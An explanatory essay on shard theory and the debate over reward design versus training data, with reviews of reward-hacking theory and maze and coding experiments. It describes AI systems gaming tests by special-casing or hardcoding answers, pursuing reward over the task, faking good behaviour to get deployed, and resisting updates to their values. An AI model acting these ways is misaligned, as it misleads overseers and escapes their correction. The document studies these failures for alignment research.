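# Shaping Training Data Instead of Perfecting Reward: The Shard Theory Research Priority

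## What Pope and Turner claim

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began it in 2022 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, linked websites where alignment researchers post and debate theory. Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The programme's founding texts are twelve posts that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) collected under the title *Shard Theory*.

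Pope and Turner start from how humans learn values, such as loyalty to friends, over a lifetime. They think this process works much like the training of a neural network, and infer that an AI system's values also grow out of its experiences in training. In their view, reward shapes those values but doesn't have to describe them. If they are right, alignment researchers could put less effort into reward specification, which means writing or learning a rule that captures what the designers want. They could put more effort into training data, by choosing which texts, tasks and situations a system learns from and in what order.

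### How reward changes a network

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Developers of language models set these weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next words slightly more probable. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with far less data. It usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights.

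A robot that collects trash serves as the example in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A person watches it and presses a button, which delivers reward, whenever it puts a piece of trash in the can. The robot's policy is the rule, stored in its weights, that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust that rule directly. In the simplest of them, the update after an action is:

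change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action

In symbols, the update is Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s), where θ represents the weights, s the situation and a the action the robot took. The learning rate α is a small constant, chosen by the developers, that keeps any one experience from overturning everything learned before. The reward R is a single number. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly raises the probability of that action in that situation. The logarithm makes the step larger for actions the policy made unlikely, which offsets how rarely they come up.

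Suppose a robot that meets a can on the floor has a 20% probability of grabbing it and an 80% probability of rolling past. These probabilities are computed from one adjustable score per option using the usual exponential formula, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the robot grabs the can and receives a reward of 1, one update raises the probability of grabbing to about 36%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 55%, a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 10%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

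Reward sets the size and sign of the update. A reward of 1 doesn't describe cans or floors. What the update changes depends on the situation and action sampled in training and on the existing weights. If the robot never presses its own reward button, no update directly strengthens button-pressing, however much reward the button would have delivered.

This division is clean only within a single update. Over a whole training run, reward changes the policy, the changed policy takes different actions, and those actions supply the next batch of data. Changing a reinforcement learner's reward function therefore also indirectly changes the data it learns from. Reward and data are easier to separate in pretraining. The same formula describes pretraining if the reward is fixed at 1 and the "action" is the word the human author wrote, so what the model learns depends almost entirely on the choice of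 text.

Some algorithms used in practice, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), replace the raw reward with an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, so a positive reward that is smaller than expected can make an action less likely. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods in this family, and also withdrew the original claim that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, since this does not hold for policy gradients in general. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

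### From updates to shards

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those in which it was reinforced. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice about Pope and Turner's essay of the same name, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. This influences the person's later decisions in similar settings. The robot's shard would be a tendency to steer towards trash when trash is in view.

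The essay assumes that most of the brain's higher machinery starts with little built-in content and learns by predicting its sensory input, while simple, genetically specified reward circuits reinforce some of what it does. Pope softened this in a June 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, denying a blank-slate view and guessing that genes and environment contribute about equally to a typical behavioural trait. On this account, genes shape values mainly through the reward circuitry rather than specifying them directly.

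Shards can conflict. Filan raised the example of people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they will want one if they see it. Pope replied that an agent with one fixed scale for weighing Oreos against fitness would have no reason to do this. The behaviour makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a different shard from the one active while a person plans the week. However, the definition of a shard does not specify how active shards combine into a decision, and in 2022 nobody had a procedure for finding a shard in a given network.

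### Turner's claim about reward

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, and many alignment researchers inferred that a sufficiently capable trained agent would want reward. Turner disputes the inference. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward with the task undone to the task done without reward. Turner expects training not to make this an agent's primary motive by default. (Specification gaming, where a system scores well by an unintended route such as hardcoding the answers to a test, is a different behaviour and falls outside the definition.)

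Turner reasons that while the robot is putting trash away, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and distances, so reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button triggers updates. By then it already has some attachment to clearing trash, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead. Turner concludes that it has a reason not to press the button. Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by saying that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner does allow that agents might acquire weaker, secondary values concerning reward, as some people seem to.

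Turner concludes more broadly from this that a reward function need not encode how good each outcome is. It is better thought of as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for what to strengthen and when. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it shapes. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of dog training. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer may first give a treat when the front paws leave the ground. The trainer does not value raised paws in themselves, but rewards them because doing so leads to the desired behaviour.

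In that second essay, Turner criticises a common two-step plan for alignment. Outer alignment means writing an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue exactly that objective. Turner thinks the plan creates difficulties that the original problem did not have. An agent that cares about high evaluations from a grader has an incentive to look for the grader's mistakes, so the grader must withstand attack by a system that may be more capable than its designers. Researchers had not managed to write such an objective even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry. Turner advised them to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to ask instead, "How do we grow good cognition inside of the trained agent?"

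Turner supports this with the human case. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising the output of his reward circuitry, so in the language of the two-step plan, human values are failures of inner alignment. Since such failures are the only process known to have produced human values, Turner takes this as evidence against a plan that forbids them. Turner gives it modest weight, around one bit, which doubles the odds. That seems about right for an argument from a single species whose learning process differs from machine learning in many respects.

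### Pope's claim about data

The claim that data matter more than other parts of training is Pope's. Pope (2023) made it in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Yudkowsky pictured a vast space of possible minds, with all of humanity in a tiny part of it. Pope answered that the minds developers could realistically build occupy a much smaller region, and that these minds differ more because of the content of their data than because of their architecture (how the network is wired) or optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). He reasons that learning processes are simple compared with data. On this view, an image model differs from a language model mostly because one learned from images and the other from text.

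Pope added a rule of thumb that progress in instilling a tendency in a model roughly follows the amount of data demonstrating it. Yudkowsky had proposed, as a test of alignment, getting an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope noted that there are roughly no examples of people doing this, but plenty of people acting on human values and of chatbots being helpful and honest. Those tendencies should therefore be easier to instil than strawberry duplication, even though duplicating a strawberry looks like the simpler goal.

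The evidence for the claim about data comes mostly from small experiments on networks that have nothing one would call values. In *My Objections*, Pope cites a result in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting 40 parameters in a network with nearly 30 million. This suggests that training on given data leaves little room for variation, but it does not compare the influence of data with that of architecture. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment that comes closer to making that comparison. Researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle. Small changes to the trained network's weights then tended to alter the radius of the whole circle, rather than produce the local bump around a single point that one might have expected. Training on circular data had made it easier for the network to learn circles. Pope later added to the transcript a study in which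 image classifiers with different architectures learned their images in much the same order. That result is evidence about the relative influence of data and architecture, but only in image classification.

Filan objected that if data determine so much, people and language models should end up quite different, because they learn from very different data. Pope partly agreed, but pointed to surprising regularities across kinds of data. The most striking was that blind people do not differ noticeably from sighted people in their morals. This example suggests that human values are robust, but it is also in tension with making the choice of data a research priority. If people with such different sensory input develop the same morals, much of that input must make little difference. Pope needs to explain which features of experience matter, and he does not do so in the interview.

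The claims about reward and data are independent. Someone could agree with Turner that reward is a reinforcement schedule and still think the schedule matters more than the choice of texts or tasks, since a dog trainer also works by designing rewards. Someone could also agree with Pope about data and expect a model to seek reward if its data contained enough examples of systems that do. The case for moving effort from reward to data needs both claims, plus a judgement that data are easier to get right.

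Pope and Turner both accept that reward matters. Yudkowsky had used the human taste for ice cream, a food absent from the environment in which humans evolved, to show how a trained system's goals can go astray. Pope explained the taste more simply. People eat ice cream, their reward circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and they become more inclined to eat it again. He took the lesson for AI to be "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Pope admitted that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. Turner agreed that, other things being equal, one should reward good acts and penalise bad ones. Somebody therefore still has to tell good acts from bad ones during training, but Pope and Turner drop the requirement that the scoring stay correct when a very capable system searches for its weak points.

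### The research priority

Turner thinks the bottleneck in alignment is learning to predict how external signals, such as a reward when the system makes someone smile, turn into internal motives. The second essay criticizes researchers for debating elaborate feedback schemes when they couldn't say what even that simple reward would produce. It also suggests concentrating on the early and middle stages of training, where supervision should matter most, because no reward function can shape a system clever enough to block or choose its own updates. The order of experiences matters for the same reason. When asked what happens if a robot stumbles on its reward button while exploring, Turner proposed changing the curriculum rather than the reward function, by having trainers keep the button away until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

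Lawrence Chan, a sympathetic critic from outside the programme, described its ambition more boldly in December 2022. In Chan's paraphrase, researchers can find a reliable map from descriptions of training to the resulting values, then use it in reverse to design curricula that reliably produce desirable values. Chan called this fairly controversial. Turner had sketched one such curriculum, for an AI that cares about diamonds, but doubted that anyone would have a precise theory of the process in time. Pope's version on AXRP is less demanding. It depends mainly on whether behaviour in training carries over to new situations consistently enough for developers to find a good training process by trial and error, and it doesn't require a loss function that captures the good perfectly.

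Neither Pope nor Turner spent 2023 training small models on carefully chosen experiences, although these aims might have suggested it. Pope and three collaborators were building tools to automatically compare the behaviour of two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. The tools would hold many conversations with both, group the conversations by theme, and flag any group in which one model appeared much more than the other. Pope's example was a model that had unexpectedly become fond of geese, which nobody would have thought to test for. Turner's group was studying the internals of models, first a maze-solving agent and then language models. In the language models, they took the difference between a model's internal activity on the word "good" and on the word "bad", added it back in while the model wrote a plan, and got a somewhat nicer plan.

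Filan remarked that this looked very unlike teaching AIs values the way humans learn them. Pope answered that developers were already doing so. Pope thought the brain, like a language model, works roughly by prediction on a huge scale followed by a little reinforcement learning, and that the remaining differences either mattered little or were better kept. For example, people can overhaul their moral outlook by private reflection with no outward sign, and Pope was glad that GPT-4's weights changed only when its developers trained it on inputs and outputs that they could see. The group also lacked the computing power for experiments on how language models are trained, though Pope's tools would at least make it quicker to see what a training process had done. But if ordinary practice is already close to what shard theory recommends, the theory gives developers little specific advice about which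 data to choose, and Pope offered little in 2023.

The theoretical writing had meanwhile slowed. Turner later explained that he had become stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew the ideas, but they seemed to him not to understand them, and he felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. More theory also seemed less urgent to him than testing a basic suspicion that real networks develop several motives, each tied to particular situations. He turned to experiments, which led first to the maze agent and, by 2025, to the question of what a model learns from pretraining text about how AIs behave.

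## The theoretical case and its critics

### The analogy with people

Pope and Turner's main evidence in 2022 came from humans. They expected genes to shape values mainly through innate rewards because genes can't directly specify something like a fear of death. The brain learns the concept of death, and genes can't locate that concept once it is learned.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputed the premise in late 2022. He argued that genes don't need to locate a finished concept, because evolution can shape motives the way it shapes retinas, by spreading genetic variants that build slightly better ones. Miller also pointed to heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. A meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49%, and the figure for political values is about 40%. For most traits,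 growing up in the same home made almost no difference.

An average heritability of about one half matches Pope's own guess. The shard theorists replied that their theory concerns how genes act rather than how much they matter. Turner's example was mathematical ability, which is probably heritable although there was little selection pressure to hard-code it. Genes might instead tune how well certain brain regions learn. This is a fair answer, since heritability measures differences between people and doesn't reveal the mechanism behind them.

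The finding about shared homes is harder to reconcile with making data the priority. Parents are the closest human equivalent to curriculum designers, yet the differences between their homes seem to have little effect on adult values. One commenter noted that twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they can't measure the culture's overall effect. Large changes in experience may still matter a great deal. And if genes work largely through the reward circuitry, the human case is evidence for the importance of designing rewards as well as experiences.

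### A curriculum for diamonds

Turner (2022) gives the programme's most detailed training plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The goal is an AI that makes a lot of diamonds but doesn't have to maximise them, since Turner thinks a maximiser would be extremely hard to build. Diamonds stand in for human values to avoid the question of what kind of future people want, and the plan counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone.

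A large network first learns to predict data that contain more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By this point, the network should have a concept of diamonds much like the human one.

Trainers then begin rewarding the robot for approaching a diamond and penalising it for approaching a sapphire, a group of five chairs, a small object of another kind or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. A robot that approached everything shiny, or everything small, would be penalised in some of these cases. Turner expects few of the network's existing concepts, apart from "diamond", to separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so the policy-gradient updates should attach the habit of approaching to "diamond". Trainers do this early, while the robot knows nothing about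 training and so can't behave well just to protect some other goal from the updates.

The tasks then become harder, progressing to simulated chess and real mazes. Each ends with the robot near a diamond and receiving a reward. Because the diamond is the one thing present every time, the diamond shard should grow more than any shard for chess or mazes. The trainers also penalize the robot for choosing two certain diamonds over a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average, and reward it for taking the gamble. This should make the robot want more diamonds instead of settling for the nearest. Turner accepts that other shards will form too, including one for gaining power and a weak one for reward.

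Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to see that further updates could change what it cares about. If diamonds still drive most of its decisions, it should reject any plan it expects to weaken its interest in them, since that would lead to fewer diamonds. Its shards then strike a kind of bargain, and the AI settles into stable preferences in which diamonds count heavily. The trainers have no control by then, so the outcome depends on what they instilled earlier.

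Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers originally posed the diamond problem, doubted nearly every step. He argued that a robot trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, and that once the trainers added tasks that require thought, their rewards would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The robot's interest in diamonds may also be an interest in glittering things, or in being near diamonds. His deepest objection was that the strength of a shard in training is a poor guide to what an AI will keep after reflection. For example, a person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only a faint unease about it, yet the unease may be what survives careful thought.

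Turner answered that the curriculum already includes tasks that require thought, and that side interests can exist alongside an interest in diamonds without replacing it. He also argued that an agent that mostly chooses by counting diamonds won't, when it reflects, choose to become an agent that makes none. This is persuasive only if the diamond shard dominates when the AI begins to reflect. One commenter suspected that shards for planning or seeking power would have the advantage because they are closest to the machinery used for reflection. Turner called Soares's worry live and legitimate, and said that a diamond shard failing to form properly was one of the main ways he expected the plan to go wrong.

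### Can anyone predict the result?

Lawrence Chan agreed that some curriculum would work in principle, but he expected developers to have trouble finding it. His evidence came from small networks that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. They do this by combining waves of a few particular frequencies. Chan trained four networks with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Three used four main frequencies and the fourth used three, and the frequencies themselves differed. An earlier network of the same design had used five.

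This is weaker evidence than it may look, because networks can use different frequencies and still give the same answers. The concern for alignment is whether systems that behave alike in training behave differently elsewhere. Chan mentioned a case closer to that, in which copies of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently after fine-tuning with different random seeds and a different order of examples. Chan also noted that a simpler kind of network with about as many weights used up to 50 frequencies for modular addition, which counts against Pope's view that architecture matters little.

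A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* raised almost the opposite worry. Turner's plan needs early lessons to influence later ones. As networks get larger, each update changes them less, and a very large network may keep many explanations of its training data instead of building on whichever came first, so the order of the lessons would matter less. The commenter was unsure, partly because developers also give larger networks more data. Turner needs order to matter enough for the curriculum to have a strong effect, but small accidents to matter little enough that someone can plan it. In 2022 neither side had experiments on large models to settle the question.

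### How accurate must reward be?

Turner also expected the plan to tolerate mistakes. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot near a wall, it may pick up a slight habit of turning at walls, but the diamond shard should survive. He expected the desired value to weaken gradually as mistakes accumulate. A commenter replied that human labelling errors may follow a pattern, in which case the AI could learn to predict the labelling process instead of learning about diamonds.

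Chan's argument from selection explains why that might happen. Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns more reward. In a narrow environment, many goals fit the reward perfectly, as in Turner's example of the red objects. As developers add tasks, fewer of these goals fit, but an agent that pursues reward directly still does well on every task. An agent with the intended goal does equally well if the reward is accurate, but earns slightly less wherever the reward contains errors.

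Another commenter said that developers don't want this outcome and will adjust training to avoid it. Chan answered that developers would then be selecting for a combination of the reward and whatever other measure they used to judge the result. Still, selection can only act on behaviour that the agent tries, and real training runs stop long before they find the best possible policy. Chan identifies a pressure towards reward-seeking that grows with the breadth and length of training, but doesn't show that it is strong enough to make agents seek reward.

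Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that Turner's claim fails for systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves and scores positions with a network trained on wins and losses. Turner replied that such a system need not care about the win signal itself, and might care about something that went along with it, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that with enough search, the program reaches the end of the game, where the true result replaces the network's estimate. Such programs will give up pieces to make a win more certain.

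Turner's later note on *Reward is not the optimization target* excludes planners like this, but Gwern argued that a policy-gradient method can also produce a network that does its own planning. Suppose a network must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left after someone swaps the levers. A network with memory that also sees its past rewards can learn to switch after about five failures, with no further change to its weights. This network clearly tracks reward, but pulling the rewarded lever is also the whole task, so the example can't show whether the network is pursuing reward or pursuing the task. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser requires that distinction.

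Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, draws a different lesson from the human case. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he notes that changing one sign in AlphaZero's reward would make it an expert at losing Reversi instead of winning. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes thinks the wrong reward function would make a powerful agent callously indifferent to human life, and that nobody knows the right one. One difficulty is that a penalty for lying in practice punishes an agent only when it gets caught.

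Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), treats human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. Pope and Turner saw the same fact as a reason to study how experience shapes values. Both readings are reasonable, because people get their innate rewards and their upbringing together. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement, and thinks they will be much harder to align than today's language models. His argument applies less directly to a model trained on a lot of text about honesty before any reinforcement learning, because that text is another source of values.

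### A small error with a bad result

Even if rewards needn't be perfect, a small error can matter more than people expect. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They show that an unhackable substitute is usually unavailable, even when designers only leave out some terms of the true reward.

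Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The best policy is to always try to leave the common state, and to move on to the goal from the intermediate state.

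Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1%. A full trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers give the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because they know it leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while making the trips earns about 1.03. An agent that maximises the designers' reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

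This error can arise from ordinary reward learning. People often choose something because of where it leads, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. But a standard reward-learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the short sequences they compare. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the method can learn each state's long-run value and treat it as the reward. They prove the disastrous result only for the three-state example and expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real settings.

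Turner's dog-training comparison offers a better defence than the argument that real training doesn't find the best policy for every reward function. That argument is weak here because the agent passes through the intermediate state on every trip and only has to try staying. In the comparison, a trainer who gives treats for raised paws stops once the dog can do more, whereas the agent's reward never changes. Rewarding a means is much safer if someone withdraws the reward in time. That supports treating reward as a schedule, but it also means someone has to design the schedule carefully.

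### Turner's reassessment

By 2025, language models often gamed their tests, and many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong about reward. In a later reassessment, Turner replied that they had confused reward optimisation with specification gaming, which doesn't require a model to value its score. Turner added that nobody can reliably tell whether a model that games a test is motivated by the score. Even a model that writes about wanting "higher reward" may only mean that it wants to do well.

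Turner withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent learns about reward too late for it to become the main motive. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. For this and other reasons, including that models may learn from their training text to predict that AIs will seek reward, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then.

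He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a model choosing reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The model would have to do this after standard training, with no instructions to seek reward and no examples of doing so, and it would also have to try to influence the reward signal. To count as spontaneous, the behaviour would have to appear without help from text about AI, for example in a model that had never read any.

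A model could cause a lot of trouble without meeting these demanding conditions. Turner's distinction defends his claim about motives much better than it defends the idea that developers can worry less about accurate rewards. A model that hard-codes answers has usually learned to do so from tests that rewarded hard-coding, whatever its motives.

### Are data and reward separate?

The proposed shift from reward to data assumes that the two are separate problems. Alignment researcher Jacob Hilton gave a reason to doubt this in a discussion of his post about alignment data. With a generic objective, such as "make whatever scores well more likely", the designers' wishes enter training only through the scored examples. Hilton argued that a good objective and good enough data are then the same thing by definition. For instance, correcting a wrong label on a pair of chatbot answers improves both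 the data and the reward function trained on it.

A commenter objected that this takes the learning method for granted, and that designers should choose data and architecture together with a theory of what the system will learn. Hilton replied that several leading proposals already use generic objectives. One is debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, and it too would fail without good data.

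Turner's diamond plan fits Hilton's description well. Including sapphires and chairs is a choice of training situations, but the robot learns to avoid them only because the trainers attach penalties to them. Turner also relies on past rewards to influence the robot's later data and so build simple habits into long plans.

The two approaches still differ partly in which situations have to be scored correctly. In a discussion of his essay on inner and outer alignment, Turner said that what matters is the reward given on "realized datapoints", meaning situations that come up in training. By contrast, a reward function that is safe to maximise has to be right about every situation a clever AI could bring about. A critic replied that errors also occur in training, as when software freezes or someone shows the robot a cubic zirconia by mistake. A good curriculum can avoid many situations that are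 hard to score, but someone still has to score the rest.

The contrast is clearest in pretraining, but people can favour working on pretraining text without accepting shard theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. They recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. One commenter on Turner's diamond plan went further, calling control of the data "basically equivalent to controlling the values", but credited this to ideas other than shard theory. Chan likes the picture of reward as a chisel but still finds the distinction between inner and outer alignment useful.

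### Selection and starting points

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to give both sides some weight. In their account, a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Its final influence also depends on its starting point, which includes what the model learned in pretraining and how easily a network can represent the motive.

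Their example is a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model. Several motives could produce the highest-scoring behaviour. The model might want reward, or it might want power later and behave well so that it gets deployed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, which is close to Turner's picture. These motives look the same in training but could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. If the reward is flawed, a model that wants what the developers want scores slightly worse than a model with any of these motives.

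That disadvantage need not be decisive. Many current models probably finish training without learning tricks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them, so they stay closer to what pretraining gave them. But this protection weakens as reinforcement learning continues. If one motive starts with a thousandth of another's influence, and its influence relative to the other grows by 1% with each update, it catches up after about 700 updates. On this account, good pretraining data matter most when the later training is short or its rewards contain few exploitable errors. With long training on flawed rewards, developers also have to fix the rewards or change the instructions to match the behaviour that is actually rewarded.

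Mallen later cautioned in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. He thinks this reflection might turn out to be the main cause of the motives it ends up with. He also expects AIs to influence one another's motives after deployment, much as human culture influences people's. Soares had raised the problem of reflection as an objection to the diamond plan in 2022, and there is still no tested account of how reflection would affect an AI trained with either a better reward function or a better curriculum.

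## Reinforcement learning experiments on reward and data

### A maze agent with two possible goals

An early experiment showed that a correct reward does not determine which goal an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The agent earned reward only for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ran competently through the maze to the empty corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

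The reward function was correct, but the cheese was in the corner in every training maze. In a second version, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither the reward nor the training mazes determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

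Turner's group later studied a similar agent, whose cheese had been somewhere in a five-by-five block at the top right in training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the paths to the cheese and to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese. An agent weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it should care about steps, but this agent seems to have had a tendency that became active when cheese was close by, which is roughly how Pope and Turner describe a shard.

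The researchers also found eleven channels, or grids of internal activity, that tracked the cheese's position. When they copied the activity of these channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. Raising one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a spot the researchers had picked, but real cheese attracted it more strongly, so they had probably missed part of the mechanism. This is good evidence that one network can contain several goals tied to different situations, although this network had only 3.5 million weights and its goals were places in a maze.

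### How many mazes does it take?

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 mazes with the cheese exactly in the corner, and earns one point whenever it reaches the cheese. The policies "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both score 100%. Raising the reward to two points wouldn't separate them, because both would still earn the same amount.

If the developers then add 50 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the corner policy never reaches it by accident, the cheese policy still scores 100%, while the corner policy gets 1,000 out of 1,050, or about 95%. The reward function is unchanged, but it now gives a higher score to the policy that pursues the intended goal.

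A gap of five percentage points may not change what the agent learns. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally sits at the far right, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Mazes can require a larger share of such levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training still produced a corner-seeking agent until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading landmark was a dish instead of the corner, 1% was enough.

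They also proved a result that explains why this can happen. Real training stops at a policy whose score is close to the best possible, and if the informative mazes are rare enough, the wrong policy's score is close enough. In the example above, training that stops at any score within 5% of the maximum could stop at the corner policy.

The proposed remedy is an algorithm that chooses mazes by regret, which is the gap between the agent's score in a maze and the best possible score there. The corner policy has a regret of 0 in each of the 1,000 original mazes and 1 in each of the 50 new ones, so the algorithm keeps choosing the new ones. Agents trained this way learned to seek the cheese when only 1% of the mazes were informative. The most reliable version required the best possible score for every maze, which developers rarely know for real tasks. In a harder game with keys and chests, one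 version that estimated the best score did worse than ordinary training.

Of the reinforcement learning experiments, this one gives the clearest support for choosing training situations carefully. The reward function stays the same, and the selection of mazes changes the goal the agent learns. However, the algorithm selects mazes by regret, which is a difference between two rewards, so the selection also depends on the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes where the two goals require different actions. If it were wrong there, their algorithm would give the agent extra practice at the wrong goal.

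### Good answers, worse behaviour

The maze agent went wrong because its training left out the situations it later faced. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) ruled out that explanation for its own results by testing a model on the same kind of problem it had trained on. Turner, who mentored the project, suggested that a model might learn to misbehave even when every answer it trained on had a good outcome.

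The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems and tests for each solution. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for that test. A system prompt, which comes before the problem, instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers then drew ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, using a second model to check for special-casing. A manual search caught two or three cases that the second model had missed. The final training set had 146 examples.

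One copy of GPT-4o-mini, trained on these answers with the original prompt attached, special-cased less often than before training. Another copy, trained on the same answers with a more innocent prompt, special-cased significantly more often than before training, and nearly as often as a copy trained in the ordinary way on only special-cased answers. One commenter thought this last comparison was misleading, because a model that sees an instruction to special-case during training may simply learn to follow instructions.

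The prompt still influenced the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. About half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. This reasoning was a response to an instruction in the original prompt. When the model trains on it without that prompt, it learns to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to, and on new problems this thinking more often leads it to write a special case.

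The same examples increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already special-cased often. The effect of a dataset therefore depends partly on how the model already behaves, which makes data harder to judge without considering the model. In every model, though, changing the prompt gave a worse result than keeping it.

Turner saw the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an answer as well as the answer itself. That goes somewhat too far, because the reasoning was part of the text the model trained on, so it's not surprising that similar reasoning became more common. As another commenter pointed out, the increase doesn't show that training strengthens the hidden processes that produced the text. Training on the code alone would have been a useful check, but the study did not include it.

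The labels were also perfect only for final answers. A grader that read the reasoning could have rejected many examples, so the result could equally be an example of incomplete reward specification. But many researchers are reluctant to grade reasoning because a model might learn to hide its intentions.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples. Apart from the changed prompt, this resembles one round of policy-gradient training with a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for all others. Azarbal and colleagues don't think their mechanism explains why commercial models game tests today.

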